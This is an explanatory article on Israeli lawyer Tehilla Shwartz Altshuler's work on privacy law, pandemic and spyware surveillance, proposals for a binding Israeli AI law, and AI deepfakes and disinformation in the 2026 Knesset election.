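# Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler on AI governance, democracy and Israeli technology regulation

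## Her work and the Israeli setting

Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler is an Israeli lawyer who studies how digital technology affects democracy and what the law should do about it. She is a senior fellow at the Israel Democracy Institute and heads its programme on democracy in the digital age. The institute is a non-partisan research centre in Jerusalem that produces policy studies and draft legislation. Her own biography on the OECD's speaker page, *Dr. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler*, lists a doctorate in law from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, postdoctoral work at Harvard's Kennedy School, and more than a decade of teaching public law at the Hebrew University's school of public policy.

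She has also worked for years on journalism ethics. She wrote the codes of ethics for Kan, Israel's public broadcaster, and for the business newspaper Globes, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Democracy in the Digital Age Program*. Since 2023 she has overseen the ethics tribunal of Israel's Journalists' Association, according to the institute's profile of her. She therefore has experience writing and applying professional codes, and she argues that such codes are not enough for AI.

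In Hebrew, she has contributed monthly to TheMarker Magazine since 2018, according to the conference organiser Cybertech, and in 2023 she published a book on regulating AI in Israel. Her English work appears on the institute's website, in newspapers such as the Jerusalem Post, and in American outlets including the Brookings Institution. She often writes with colleagues, most often Rachel Aridor Hershkovitz, a privacy lawyer at the institute, and several of the proposals below are their joint work.

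### Kinds of regulation

Israel has no formal constitution. The Knesset, its parliament, has passed a series of Basic Laws, one of which protects human dignity and liberty and includes a right to privacy. The Privacy Protection Law of 1981 contains the detailed rules. According to Aridor Hershkovitz (2026), in *Reforming Privacy Law in Israel*, the law's drafters had eavesdropping and the reading of other people's letters in mind. A Knesset committee added a chapter on computer databases while the bill was under debate. Israel has no general AI law.

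AI regulation can be soft or binding. Under soft regulation, the government might publish a principle that AI systems used to score loan applicants should be fair and explainable, but a bank that ignored it would risk nothing worse than embarrassment. Under binding regulation, the law would require the bank to give refused applicants its reasons, and a regulator or a court could penalise it if it did not.

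How widely a rule applies is separate from whether it is binding. Under sectoral regulation, the banking supervisor writes rules for banks, while a hospital that ranks patients with similar software follows health officials' rules, if there are any. Under horizontal regulation, one set of rules covers both. The European Union's AI Act is horizontal and binding, and it sets red lines, which are uses it forbids outright. But sectoral rules can also be binding, and a horizontal measure, such as a national code of AI ethics, can be non-binding.

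### A new privacy law

Shwartz Altshuler's preference for binding law predates her work on AI regulation. In May 2016 she and Aridor Hershkovitz started a project with Haim Ravia, a technology lawyer, to replace the 1981 law. In 2018 and 2019 she led the drafting team, whose members came from government, industry, universities and civil society. The institute published the result in November 2019.

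The bill mainly targeted the principle, found in Israeli law and much privacy law elsewhere, that an intrusion is acceptable if the person agreed to it. In *Privacy Protection Bill, 2019-5779*, their summary of the bill, Aridor-Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2019) called requests for consent a common way of "laundering violations" of privacy. Parents who accept cameras in a preschool for their children's safety cannot foresee that software may later use the footage to rank the children by ability. Most people do not read terms of service, and will hand over data for a small benefit even though they tell researchers they care about privacy. One person's consent can also expose others, as when a genetic sample reveals facts about relatives.

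They therefore wanted to move the burden from the user to whoever processes the data. A company would have to justify its use of personal information on one of several grounds set out in the statute, with consent placed last. Users could withdraw their consent at any time, which was meant to make companies reluctant to rely on it.

The argument went further than consumer protection. Companies that profile people to sell them things can use the same profiles to influence their votes, and the two researchers pointed to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over the use of personal data in election campaigns. They wanted courts to treat privacy, like free expression, as a condition of democratic life as well as an individual right. They conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated a fully convincing AI system for finding persuadable people and changing their minds.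 This part of their case rested on a danger they expected, and it is weaker than their case against consent.

Under one clause, people would have a right to an explanation when a decision was based mainly on automatic processing and significantly affected one of their statutory rights or duties. This would cover a decision about a welfare benefit but might not cover the loan applicant, since no statute entitles anyone to a loan.

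There was also a commercial argument. In 2011 the European Commission recognised Israel's privacy law as adequate, which lets companies move personal data from Europe to Israel without extra safeguards. In the Calcalist interview *Israel's Privacy Laws Dawdling Will Be Catastrophic, Says Law Researcher*, Shwartz Altshuler said people in the industry expected that Israel would probably lose this status. The Commission kept the recognition in place when it finished its review in January 2024.

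The Knesset never passed the institute's 2019 bill. According to Aridor Hershkovitz, it was the main basis for a bill that Knesset member Gilad Kariv introduced in 2022, which also failed, and it helped in some of the committee debates on Amendment 13, a reform the Knesset adopted in August 2024. The amendment took effect a year later. It widened the law's definitions, strengthened the Privacy Protection Authority (the regulator within the Justice Ministry) and introduced a duty to appoint privacy officers. It did not update the rules on when an organisation may process personal data. Justice Ministry officials had argued for a partial reform and promised a substantive one later. The law still lacks a clear list of legitimate uses, which was the central idea of the 2019 bill.

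### Voter data in the 2020 election

Within three months of publishing the bill, the two researchers could apply it to an election. By law, Israeli parties receive a digital copy of the voter register, which they may use only to contest the election and contact voters. Before the March 2020 election, Likud used an app called Elector, which could combine the register with information on who supported the party and, on election day, who had already voted. Shoval (2020) reported in *The Israeli Central Elections Committee Cannot Enforce Privacy Laws Against Political Parties* that a security breach in the app then exposed the personal data of more than six million voters.

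The Israel Democracy Institute's *Stop the Use by All Parties of Election-Management Software* describes an opinion that Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz sent to Justice Neal Hendel, chair of the Central Elections Committee, which runs national elections. They asked him to freeze the data-collection tools in election-management software until the legislature, the committee or the privacy regulator had written rules for them. They also asked him to ban polling-station staff from using the software, because the state pays them to run the vote, not to collect data for their parties. They argued that Hendel had the power to act because there was a regulatory vacuum.

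In the Central Elections Committee, Hendel dismissed a petition by two lawyers for an order against the app. Hendel explained that the law on election propaganda lists the statutes whose breach the chair may stop by injunction, and the privacy law is not among them. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2017 that the chair may not go beyond that list. Hendel saw no vacuum, since enforcement belonged to the Privacy Protection Authority. Having dismissed the petition, Hendel found no need to admit the researchers' opinion.

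The attorney general read the statute the same way, and the 2017 ruling seems to have left Hendel little room to read it differently. But the official in charge of the election could not act, and the petitioners complained that the regulator who could act was failing to. Party representatives had for years ticked off voters on paper lists. Hendel asked whether a practice that was tolerable on paper was still tolerable when an app could send the same list anywhere, and whether ballot secrecy covers the fact of having voted. Hendel proposed to consider appointing a public committee on these questions after the election, headed by a retired Supreme Court justice.

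### Tracking the pandemic

Two weeks after that election, the government turned to a far larger store of data. On 17 March 2020 it issued emergency regulations that allowed the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, to trace people who had been near coronavirus patients (Library of Congress, 2020). The service used a secret database known as "the Tool". In Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works*, Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz described the procedure. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet a patient's name, identity number and phone number. The Shin Bet searched records that phone companies must supply on every customer, covering location, calls, texts and browsing history but not the content of messages. It then returned the names of everyone who had spent at least 15 minutes within two metres of the patient in the previous fortnight, and the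 ministry ordered them into quarantine by text message.

No court approved these searches and no independent body monitored them. The prime minister and attorney general received a quarterly report, and a Knesset subcommittee received a yearly one in closed session.

In *Digital Contact Tracing and the Coronavirus*, Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz (2020) thought that giving up digital tracing would be a mistake and would reinforce the belief that privacy and innovation cannot coexist. They proposed a voluntary app that would use Bluetooth to record that two phones had been close together, but not where. Data would leave the phone only after a positive test, and would go only to civilian agencies with no powers of investigation or enforcement. People without smartphones could carry a smartcard or a wearable device.

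The government reasonably replied that a voluntary app works only if enough people install it, and that roughly half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis do not own smartphones. After the Tool's first week, the Health Ministry told the Knesset that human investigators had found a third of the known sources of infection and the Shin Bet the rest. The researchers objected that this compared the Tool with human investigators rather than with a good app. The objection is fair, but it does not show that an app would have worked. The ministry's own voluntary app, Hamagen, was installed on 1.5 million phones but needed about 4.5 million, and a third of its users later removed it. It relied on satellite positioning, which works poorly indoors, and the ministry never promoted it properly, as Reichman University's *The Technological Tracking Strategy during Covid-19* notes. France built a Bluetooth app,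 but without the support from Apple and Google that such apps need to run well on iPhones. The researchers themselves report that it warned 14 people in its first three weeks, after two million downloads.

Shwartz Altshuler also disputed the Health Ministry's figures on how well the Tool worked. Deccan Herald's *Israel's coronavirus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* reports that the ministry credited the Tool with finding 46,000 infected people and traditional contact tracing with finding 63,000. Based on her own analysis of official data, she believed the Shin Bet had found far fewer infected people than the contact tracers had, and she estimated that at least 100,000 people had wrongly gone into quarantine.

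The courts and the Knesset narrowed the programme by stages:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | The Supreme Court required the government to base the tracking on legislation |
| July 2020 | The Knesset passed a temporary law |
| March 2021 | The Supreme Court confined the tracking largely to patients who did not cooperate with investigators; a Knesset committee then ended it |
| Late 2021 | The government revived it for the Omicron variant and dropped it after five days |

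The judges in the 2021 ruling accepted that the tracking harmed a constitutional right but declined to strike down the law, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, from Israel's Mission in Geneva. The Omicron episode ended for political reasons. Amir Cahane, a lawyer who also wrote for the Israel Democracy Institute, concluded in its *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* that opposition from Knesset members of several parties had deterred the government from seeking a new law. Before the 2021 ruling, Shwartz Altshuler had warned in a story carried by Arab News that the authorities would "use it again", and within the year they did, at least for a health emergency.

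### The police and Pegasus

On 18 January 2022, the newspaper Calcalist reported that the Israeli police had used Pegasus against citizens, including political activists (Verfassungsblog, *When Your Own Spyware Hits Home*, 2022). Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO, gives its operator access to a phone's contents and can switch on the microphone and camera.

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The NSO Scandal Should be an Earthquake for the Israel Police*, Shwartz Altshuler argued that using such a system without a warrant was illegal and no different from the unauthorised use of a weapon. She also called for new privacy legislation. *NSO in Israel*, written with Cahane for the same institute, proposed a "privacy czar" as part of a new approach to overseeing surveillance technology. *Police cannot be allowed to use anti-terror tools against suspects* (Shwartz-Altshuler and Brun,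 2022), written with Itai Brun, a retired brigadier general, held that the debate over how to define Pegasus in law missed the point, because the real question was whether police should have counter-terrorism tools at all. These positions are in some tension, since a czar would supervise the use of spyware, while the argument with Brun leads towards prohibiting its use by police.

She and Cahane had written "if the reports are correct", but the reports turned out to be mostly wrong. In August 2022 an official inquiry rejected most of Calcalist's allegations, although it did find problems in the law and in police procedure, according to Lawfare's *Stay Calm and Proceed With Caution*. These findings make the scandal much less serious but do not much weaken the complaint about oversight. Two months later the government affirmed the independence of the Privacy Protection Authority, but this fell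 some way short of creating a czar. The authority remained a unit of the Justice Ministry, and its independence rested on a cabinet decision that a later cabinet could reverse.

In *Israel's Snowden Moment*, Shwartz Altshuler (2023) connected the Tool and Pegasus through "function creep", in which a technology justified for one purpose spreads to others that nobody had debated. The title refers to Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by American intelligence in 2013. She also admitted in the Sapir essay that she had wrongly expected an outcry when she first wrote about the Tool. She and Aridor Hershkovitz had suggested one explanation in 2020, that Israelis tend to trust their security agencies. If so, public pressure is a weak check on surveillance in Israel, and limiting it depends more on what the law forbids.

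## The case for a binding AI law in Israel

On 30 October 2022 Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology published a draft AI policy, *Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Israel*, for public comment. In her covering letter, the minister wrote that this was the first time an Israeli government had put AI policy principles before the public, and she listed invasions of privacy, cyberattacks and discriminatory decisions among the risks. But her ministry wanted soft, sectoral regulation and recommended against a general AI law "at this stage", partly because nobody could yet say which uses of AI would matter or what legal changes they would require. Each regulator would examine its own field and add rules only where it found a need. Meanwhile, companies would follow a list of ethical principles voluntarily.

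Shwartz Altshuler replied on 24 December with Cahane, the lawyer Gadi Perl, and Ori Freiman, a researcher at McMaster University in Canada. In *Opinion on the Principles of Policy, Regulation and Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they praised the ministry's work as thorough but accepted soft regulation only as a temporary measure while the government drafted a statute.

### The objections to the draft

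The four argued that voluntary rules depend on the goodwill of companies. A developer will probably follow a principle of reliability because it has commercial reasons to make its product reliable. A credit-scoring company may earn more by ignoring a principle of equality, and if its model is opaque, outsiders will struggle to notice. Facial recognition is a real example. In 2020 IBM and Microsoft announced that they would not sell the technology to police, but Clearview AI, a young company whose business depended on it, kept selling it. By 2021 police in at least 24 countries had used Clearview's software. The researchers also warned of "ethics washing", in which an industry encourages lofty discussion of ethics to delay effective regulation. They gave no Israeli example of this, and the Clearview case is better evidence for their argument.

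In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes some of a company's duties during a supervised trial. They also argued that a company without such duties has little reason to enter one. This is true in fields without binding rules, but a bank or a hospital already has legal duties that a regulator could ease.

They also thought that Israel could not properly debate red lines without a law that sorted uses of AI by risk. A principle such as "human at the centre" does not settle whether police may scan the faces in a crowd, or whether an employer may use software that supposedly reads emotions. The researchers wanted the state to be able to ban some uses permanently and others until the technology matured. They overstated the need for a statute here, since people can debate red lines before any law exists, as the four were doing, although companies can ignore the result if it is only guidance.

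They were also concerned that Israel would become a "backyard" where companies develop and test systems that other countries forbid. They cited a 2022 study by Yom-Tov and Ofran, which linked new privacy laws in Europe and California to a move of clinical trials towards countries with weaker data protection. The study offers some support for this concern, but it shows only an association and covers medical research rather than AI.

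The four warned that Israel might also satisfy foreign regulators while giving its own citizens less protection, a possibility they described as bordering on the absurd. The privacy regulator had considered such a scheme in 2022, with extra duties only for data from the European Union, and a version of it became law. Since January 2025, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), people have been able to demand that a company erase data from Europe that it obtained unlawfully or no longer needs. For other data, the guide describes only a right to have wrong, incomplete or outdated information corrected or deleted.

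The ministry's draft covered only the private sector. The researchers objected that public bodies also use AI, in decisions on welfare, tax and law enforcement that can change a person's life. The two sectors are also hard to separate, because the state buys software from private companies and the standards in its tenders affect what those companies build for other customers.

They wanted the Justice Ministry to take charge of the legislation, because the Innovation Ministry exists to help industry advance. This would probably not have changed much. *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, 2023) still settled on soft regulation, even though the Justice Ministry's own legislation department worked on it.

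### The proposed law and police facial recognition

The four proposed a horizontal law combined with sectoral rules. The horizontal law could require the government to register all its AI and automated decision systems, whatever their risk. It could also require chatbots to identify themselves, require labels on AI-made text and images, and set the red lines. Regulators would add rules suited to their own fields. The researchers' examples included a New York City rule that requires employers to obtain independent bias audits of hiring software, and an Illinois law that requires them to tell applicants that AI will assess their video interviews. They thought sectoral rules alone could contradict one another and leave some uses without a regulator.

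They wanted Israel's red lines to include at least the prohibitions in the EU AI Act, which was then still a proposal. These covered social scoring by public authorities and real-time biometric identification for law enforcement, such as live facial recognition. The only exceptions would be for national security, and security agencies would have to use the systems proportionately and only when needed.

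Suppose the police want to connect the cameras in a city square to software that compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. The ministry's draft would have given the supplier voluntary principles to consider and would not have covered the police at all. The researchers' proposal would ban the police from running the live search, even if the software were accurate. It would allow a security agency to run the search to find someone about to carry out an attack, provided the search was proportionate. A ban on real-time use would not stop the police from searching recorded footage the next day, so other rules would have to deal with that.

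With the Shin Bet's pandemic tracking in mind, the researchers warned against labelling civilian problems as security matters, since broad security exemptions would let security systems spread into civilian life. But they left a serious gap by not naming a judge or other outside body to decide whether a search really served national security.

### What the 2023 book added

The opinion dealt mainly with what the law should contain, while *Human, Machine, State* (Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler, 2023) dealt more with how a regulator would apply it.

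They proposed that the regulator assess first how dangerous a system is as designed, and then how much harm it could do outside its intended role. Live facial recognition for police would raise concern at the first step, because its purpose is to identify people in public. A customer-service chatbot might pass the first step easily but raise concern at the second, if the model behind it could also help someone write malicious software. The second step reflects their observation that AI systems increasingly show abilities their developers neither intended nor predicted. The results would inform decisions on whether to train or release a model, and on how much documentation, auditing and security to require.

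Assessing a system also requires some knowledge of how it works. The December opinion drew on a 2022 study of algorithmic transparency by Perl and Shwartz Altshuler for its account of opaque systems and the stages of their development. On the data stage, the four asked whether an Israeli product should be allowed to learn from data gathered through social scoring in China, and they compared this to a criminal court using intelligence obtained by torture abroad. In the book, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler accepted that some systems cannot explain a particular output, and they proposed an alternative form of transparency for those cases so that a transparency duty would not block useful technologies. They also wanted developers to document their data, models and working procedures, because nobody can trace a failure to its cause without records.

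They recommended that an AI unit within the Regulatory Authority, an existing government body, act as the regulator for at least the first few years. The unit would advise sector regulators and take responsibility for products that had no regulator. It would also comment on government tenders and give its views to the Knesset and the courts. The government could fund it by cabinet resolution, without waiting for an AI law.

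This mostly fits the earlier call for Justice Ministry leadership, since the ministry would draft the law and the unit would supervise its use. But the book also has the unit help formulate the horizontal legislation, a task the opinion had assigned to the ministry. The government would have to decide which of them had the final say.

The opinion and the book both proposed work that could start at once. The opinion called for updates to the laws on copyright, privacy, evidence and government procurement, with the Justice Ministry leading the work and setting deadlines. The book added competition and consumer protection law to the list. It also proposed that regulators publish guidelines before any statute existed, so that companies could prepare and courts could consult them.

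### Flexibility and legal certainty

The government had good reasons to be cautious. High-tech produces 18% of Israel's GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States, according to *Proactive caution*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Israel's AI Policy*, the slides for a talk by Sharir and Felber, officials at the Education and Justice Ministries, lists this dependence among Israel's difficulties, along with a market of limited purchasing power and a tendency to follow global regulation. It presents sectoral rules, sandboxes and adaptable policies as the opportunity. A small country that legislates early may burden its main industry with rules that differ from those the rest of the world later adopts.

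The researchers replied that the ministry had described only the conflict between rights and innovation and had ignored the benefits of legal certainty. A company that knows the legal limits can avoid building a product it will later have to withdraw. Exporters must meet foreign standards anyway, and these are usually stricter than Israel's. In the book, Cahane and Shwartz Altshuler added that early regulation can meet less resistance, because companies have not yet invested much in their products, but accepted that waiting is sometimes better.

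The argument about exporters is persuasive for companies that sell to Europe. It is weaker for a start-up that sells only in Israel or the United States, which might know exactly what an Israeli law required and still be unable to afford to comply. Companies can also sometimes get certainty without a statute. In December 2022, six days before the researchers sent their opinion, the Justice Ministry published its view that developers may in most cases train AI on copyrighted works without permission. That gave companies considerable guidance, though a court could still disagree with it. Neither side measured how regulation affects Israeli companies, so both rely largely on plausible reasoning.

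### The final policy and the rules in late 2026

Ofir Akunis, by then the innovation minister, endorsed the final policy on 13 December 2023, with the draft's main choices intact. Haim Ravia, who had worked with Shwartz Altshuler on the 2019 privacy bill, and a colleague described it as guidance for ministries and regulators (Ravia and Hammer (2023), in *Israel Publishes AI Regulatory Policy Document*). The policy lists risks such as discrimination, opacity and loss of privacy, and leaves each regulator to handle them in its own field, preferably with flexible tools. It provides for a steering committee and a knowledge centre, but no general law.

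Three years later Israel still has no such law. The Knesset has not passed any of the AI bills before it, including proposals on deepfakes, according to the 2026 guide to Israeli AI law from the directory Legal 500. Chambers found no categorical ban on any use of AI, but thought a court would probably reject social scoring as unreasonable or unconstitutional. So Israel has not adopted the ban on live facial recognition that the four researchers wanted, and general law still governs police use of it.

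The courts have set some of the rules that the legislature has not. In March 2026, in a case involving the municipality of Ramat Gan, the Supreme Court held that relying on AI output without human verification amounts to negligence or an administrative flaw. It barred officials from delegating their discretion to automated systems when individual rights are at stake. It has also ruled that businesses must be open with consumers who are dealing with a chatbot. In 2022 the researchers had called for human involvement in decisions with serious effects and for chatbots to be identified as such. They had also predicted that if the state did not legislate, market forces and judge-made law would regulate AI, and not necessarily well. The rulings bear out that prediction, though the outcome looks better than the researchers feared. But a court can rule only when a case reaches it, and it cannot set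 up a register of government systems or a regulator to run one.

In May 2026, the National Digital Directorate published a guide to responsible AI use in the public sector, which calls for people to check AI systems for errors and bias. The guide partly fills the gap that the four had criticised, but it is not binding.

AI regulation has advanced further in some sectors than in others. In November 2026 the Israel Securities Authority proposed a directive that would require investment advisers and portfolio managers to assess the risks of their AI systems and tell clients about them, with stricter duties for high-risk uses. *AI Regulation* (2026), a news page from the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande, gives 6 December as the deadline for comments. A job applicant rejected by software has no comparable AI rule to rely on, only general law such as the ban on employment discrimination. The Legal 500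 guide advises employers to reduce the risk of being sued by voluntarily following standards like those of New York City or California, but an employer that ignores this advice breaks no AI rule.

The strongest binding rules for AI come from privacy law. Amendment 13 allows the Privacy Protection Authority to fine organisations and suspend unlawful processing. In April 2025 the authority published draft guidelines that apply the privacy law to every stage of an AI system, from training to use. They treat an AI system's conclusions about someone, such as a predicted illness, as personal data, and they prohibit collecting personal data from websites to train AI without a legal basis.

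The Justice Ministry has now gone further by publishing a draft Amendment 15 for public comment, as NEWSru.co.il's *Israel's Justice Ministry Publishes a Draft Law on the "Right to Be Forgotten"* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026. The draft would give people a general right to demand deletion of their data, with exceptions for journalism and some other purposes. It would expressly cover foreign companies that serve Israelis, including AI companies that collect data. It would also set out legal grounds other than consent for using data, as the institute's 2019 bill had proposed. If the Knesset adopts it, Israelis will gain much of the protection that European data already receives in Israel. However, the draft regulates data and would leave many questions about AI to other laws.

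No single body leads AI regulation in the way Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues proposed. The government has created a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, but its main purpose is to build up the industry. The measures in its August 2026 plan, as listed in The Jerusalem Post's *From supercomputers to quantum tech, Israel's AI strategy remains fragmented*, include school lessons, a quantum computer and the purchase of up to 100,000 Nvidia processors, but no rules for AI.

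### The "Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect"

Five months after the final policy, Shwartz Altshuler offered a different account of why Israel had not legislated. *'Mumbai and Tel Aviv Effect'* (Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler, 2024), a report for the Observer Research Foundation, compared Israel with India. Both countries are subject to the "Brussels Effect", in which companies and governments elsewhere adopt European rules to keep access to the European market. Both are also subject to what Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler called the "Washington Effect", the influence of America's preference for self-regulation. Officials talk about aligning with Europe, but under pressure from local technology companies they end up closer to the American model.

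The authors wanted each country to start from its own weaknesses. Israel and India will probably depend on AI models developed abroad, which may work less well in Hebrew or in India's many languages. Both countries face serious security threats, and both should watch for large companies buying promising start-ups in ways that suppress competition. The authors suggested selective trials of AI products, combined with limited liability for the companies that make and market them. Local law would set priorities and duties, while international technical standards would supply details that experts could update more quickly than a parliament could.

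Much of this is consistent with her earlier work. The 2022 opinion held that harmony with foreign law did not require identical rules. The 2024 report still called for enforceable legislation and described ethics alone as "insufficient".

The 2022 and 2024 positions differ on which uses of AI to ban. In 2022 she and her colleagues treated the European bans as a minimum, including the ban on real-time biometric identification by police. In 2024 she and Luthra wrote that Europe could not be the "sole decision-maker" on which uses to ban, and that live facial recognition by police, though a pressing concern in Europe, might not be one elsewhere. Part of their reasoning would support stricter rules than Europe's, since they pointed out that a system Europe classes as medium-risk can do serious harm in a less widely used language. A country can add protections of that kind and still keep the European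 minimum. Their view of facial recognition is harder to reconcile with that minimum. They did not explain why the technology should worry Israelis less than Europeans, and she and her colleagues had insisted in 2022 that Israelis deserved no less protection than foreigners.

They did not withdraw the call for a ban, so this looks like a change of priorities and a more independent attitude to Europe, not a retreat from binding law. A few months later, as the EU AI Act was about to take effect, she told CTech that "Europe is setting international standards", which acknowledges Europe's influence but leaves open how closely Israel should follow it. She and Luthra ranked the use of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to interfere in elections higher on their list than facial recognition. They considered Israel and India especially vulnerable to such interference because both countries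 have complex societies and geopolitical situations.

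## AI and the 2026 Knesset election

Israel elected a new Knesset on 27 October 2026. Months earlier, Shwartz Altshuler had warned in *Israel's first AI-era elections will put democracy to the test* that the country was unprepared for its first election since convincing fakes became easy to make. She used "election integrity" to mean that parties compete on equal terms and that voters can form their opinions freely, from reliable information. Campaigns have always tried to change how people vote. She thought they now also try to influence whether people vote and whether they accept the result, and that AI would help them.

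### How AI could affect the vote

The most direct danger she described was a deepfake sent on election day to keep people at home. It might be a voice message about violence at the polling station that seems to come from a friend.

Chatbots could have a slower effect. In Jewish Insider's *Experts raise red flags over AI's potential to disrupt Israel's next election*, published the year before the vote, she predicted that Israelis would ask chatbots whether to vote and for whom. She was more worried because many people also rely on them for emotional support. But in an article of her own, she acknowledged that nobody yet fully understood how persuasive chatbots were.

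A chatbot whose maker has no political aim can also mislead people if someone has manipulated the sources it draws on. Shwartz Altshuler told Jewish Insider that people had already set up fake news sites and planted posts on Reddit so that chatbots would give users abroad more pro-Israel answers. The same methods would work on Israeli voters, though she gave no example of anyone trying this.

AI also lets a campaign write a different message for each voter, based on that person's fears or hopes. She suggested that software that reads emotions from faces could make these messages more precise. This suggestion is the weakest part of her account, since scientists dispute whether faces reveal emotions reliably.

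Finally, AI can produce dozens of slightly different versions of one message. Platforms find coordinated campaigns partly by looking for repeated text, so the variations help a campaign escape detection. As fakes multiply, people also find true reports harder to believe. A politician caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage known as the "liars' dividend".

Yuval Dror, a former dean of media studies who hosts a technology podcast, disagreed with Shwartz Altshuler mainly about deepfakes, which worried him less. He told Jewish Insider that people usually recognise fake video and that its main effect would be to make campaigns cheaper. He was more concerned about AI-written text, which is harder to detect and can make a few people look like a popular movement. Shwartz Altshuler shared his concern about this kind of flooding.

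### A faked postponement

In one of her examples, a voter sees a video of the chair of the Central Elections Committee announcing that the election has been postponed. An Israeli could believe this, because the Knesset can extend its own term in special circumstances if 80 of its 120 members agree.

The video would only have to keep some people at home until the polls closed, without changing anyone's opinion, and its maker could send it mainly to towns that favour one side. The committee would have to find out about it, which is difficult when it spreads through private WhatsApp groups, and then publish a denial. If the chair made the denial on video, voters would have to decide which of two recordings of the same judge was real.

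The law could do little by then. The chair can order a party to remove a video, but such an order is of little use against an anonymous sender abroad. The last resort would be to annul the election, as Romania did in 2024 after an online influence campaign. Annulment might give the people behind the video much of what they wanted.

However, a false claim that the election has been postponed is fairly easy to disprove, since reporters and party workers across the country can see that polling stations are open. The message about violence at one polling station may be more dangerous, because few people could check it and it would seem to come from someone the voter trusts.

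### The 1959 law and her remedies

The Elections (Propaganda Methods) Law of 1959 governs how parties campaign. For example, it restricts the use of army property in campaign material. Section 13 forbids campaigning that unfairly interferes with another party's campaign. Section 17b lets the committee's chair issue injunctions, but only under a limited list of statutes, and that limit stopped Justice Hendel in the Elector case. According to ynetnews' *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*, a rule introduced in 2022 requires election advertisements to disclose who is behind them.

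Another statute, the Knesset Elections Law, deals with corrupt ways of winning votes, and its Section 122 prohibits influencing voters with curses, ostracism, boycotts and amulets. Shwartz Altshuler asked what the curses and amulets of 2026 were, but she did not answer the question. Police and prosecutors would need a precise definition before they could enforce an updated offence.

Her main complaint was that neither law defined election interference for the digital age. When she spoke to Jewish Insider, Israel also had no law requiring labels on AI-made content, and she said most of the new tools fell into a "grey area" in which campaigns would "do what they want". She did not expect the coalition to close the gap before the vote.

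Her most practical remedies predate current AI tools. In a paper on digital campaigning, Shwartz Altshuler (2021) proposed letting the committee's chair issue restraining orders over direct mailings and the management of voter databases. She would also have let the chair act against propaganda that broke statutes not listed in the 1959 law, but only in exceptional cases that seriously threatened a free and fair election. She also wanted stricter rules on how candidates protect the data they collect. These changes would have dealt with the problem Hendel faced, but they would also have given one judge considerable power over political speech during a campaign, which is a good reason for the limit to exceptional cases.

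### The Bennett and Lapid image

Early in the election year, Likud's official accounts posted an image of Naftali Bennett and Yair Lapid, two former prime ministers who opposed Benjamin Netanyahu, standing with the leaders of Israel's Arab parties. The Arab leaders had met the week before and agreed to revive their electoral alliance, the Joint List, but The Jewish Chronicle reported that Bennett and Lapid were not at the meeting and had no part in the deal. The false image was probably more believable because it built on a real event.

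Bennett's party complained to the police and Lapid's wrote to the committee's chair, Justice Noam Sohlberg. Shwartz Altshuler called these steps largely symbolic. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Fabricated Bennett/Lapid Image and the New Age of Election Propaganda*, she asked for a rule against any AI-generated election propaganda that portrays political rivals. She argued that such material was already unfair interference under Section 13, so the committee and the police could act without waiting for the Knesset.

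She had less faith in labels. A general notice that a picture was "created using artificial intelligence" does not tell the viewer whether the people are fake or only the background. She also cited studies that found fewer than a third of AI-made images and videos on five large platforms carried proper labels.

Bennett then petitioned Sohlberg and won. *Deepfake and Election Campaign Law*, a summary of the case by the law firm S. Horowitz, explains that Sohlberg found a breach of Section 13, partly because the image looked authentic. He noted that nobody had submitted evidence, such as an expert opinion, that Likud had used AI, but the breach did not depend on it. He wrote that free political speech does not include the "freedom to fabricate reality".

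Likud had to remove the image from all its accounts and pay 8,500 shekels in costs, Israel National News reported. Sohlberg refused to order a correction because Bennett had waited a week to file the petition and a correction might spread the false claim again. He also declined to require labels on AI content in general, saying the legislature should have the first opportunity to do so.

Sohlberg's test also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software, which made it broader than the rule Shwartz Altshuler wanted. But it was narrower in that he thought a clear label might well have prevented the breach. The case shows that the 1959 law can deal with a deepfake when a known party publishes it and a rival complains. But the image reached WhatsApp and Telegram groups within minutes, and an order to Likud could not remove it from them.

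### Satire and free speech

Another Likud image, described by The Forward, showed Bennett and Lapid as children in the back of a car driven by Mansour Abbas, the leader of Ra'am, an Arab party. Nobody would take it for a photograph. A newspaper cartoonist could draw the same scene, and parties must be free to claim that the two men would depend on Abbas. The image would probably be lawful under Sohlberg's reasoning, but Shwartz Altshuler's rule, read literally, would ban it because AI made it and it portrays rivals.

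Her rule leaves room for comedians and ordinary citizens, since it applies only to election propaganda. It is also quick to apply, because the chair would not have to decide how realistic an image was. But politicians use satire too, and a ban based on the tool used would forbid an AI cartoon while allowing a hand-drawn one.

A test based on deception would address the danger better. In a 2021 case about a fake video of Lapid, Justice Uzi Vogelman defined a deepfake as content that would make a reasonable viewer believe someone did or said something they had not. The Jerusalem Post also called for deception to be the red line in an editorial that distinguished an absurd caricature from a recording made to convince voters that a candidate had said something he never said.

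Such a test would still permit some cruel material. The editorial discussed an AI-made Likud video in which Gadi Eisenkot, the leader of the opposition party Yashar, turned away from a figure in an "Israeli unity" shirt to embrace Abbas. Critics thought the figure looked like Eisenkot's son Gal, who was killed in Gaza in 2023. Likud said it had not intended any resemblance and replaced the figure with a woman. Critics were objecting to cruelty to a bereaved father, and adding a label to the video would not have resolved that objection.

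### The committee's rules

By the start of the campaign, Sohlberg had issued temporary labelling rules. According to The Jerusalem Post, they applied to digitally created or substantially altered campaign material that viewers could mistake for authentic. The label had to be prominent and stay on screen throughout the relevant footage, and audio needed a warning at the beginning and end. Failure to label could count as a breach of the law.

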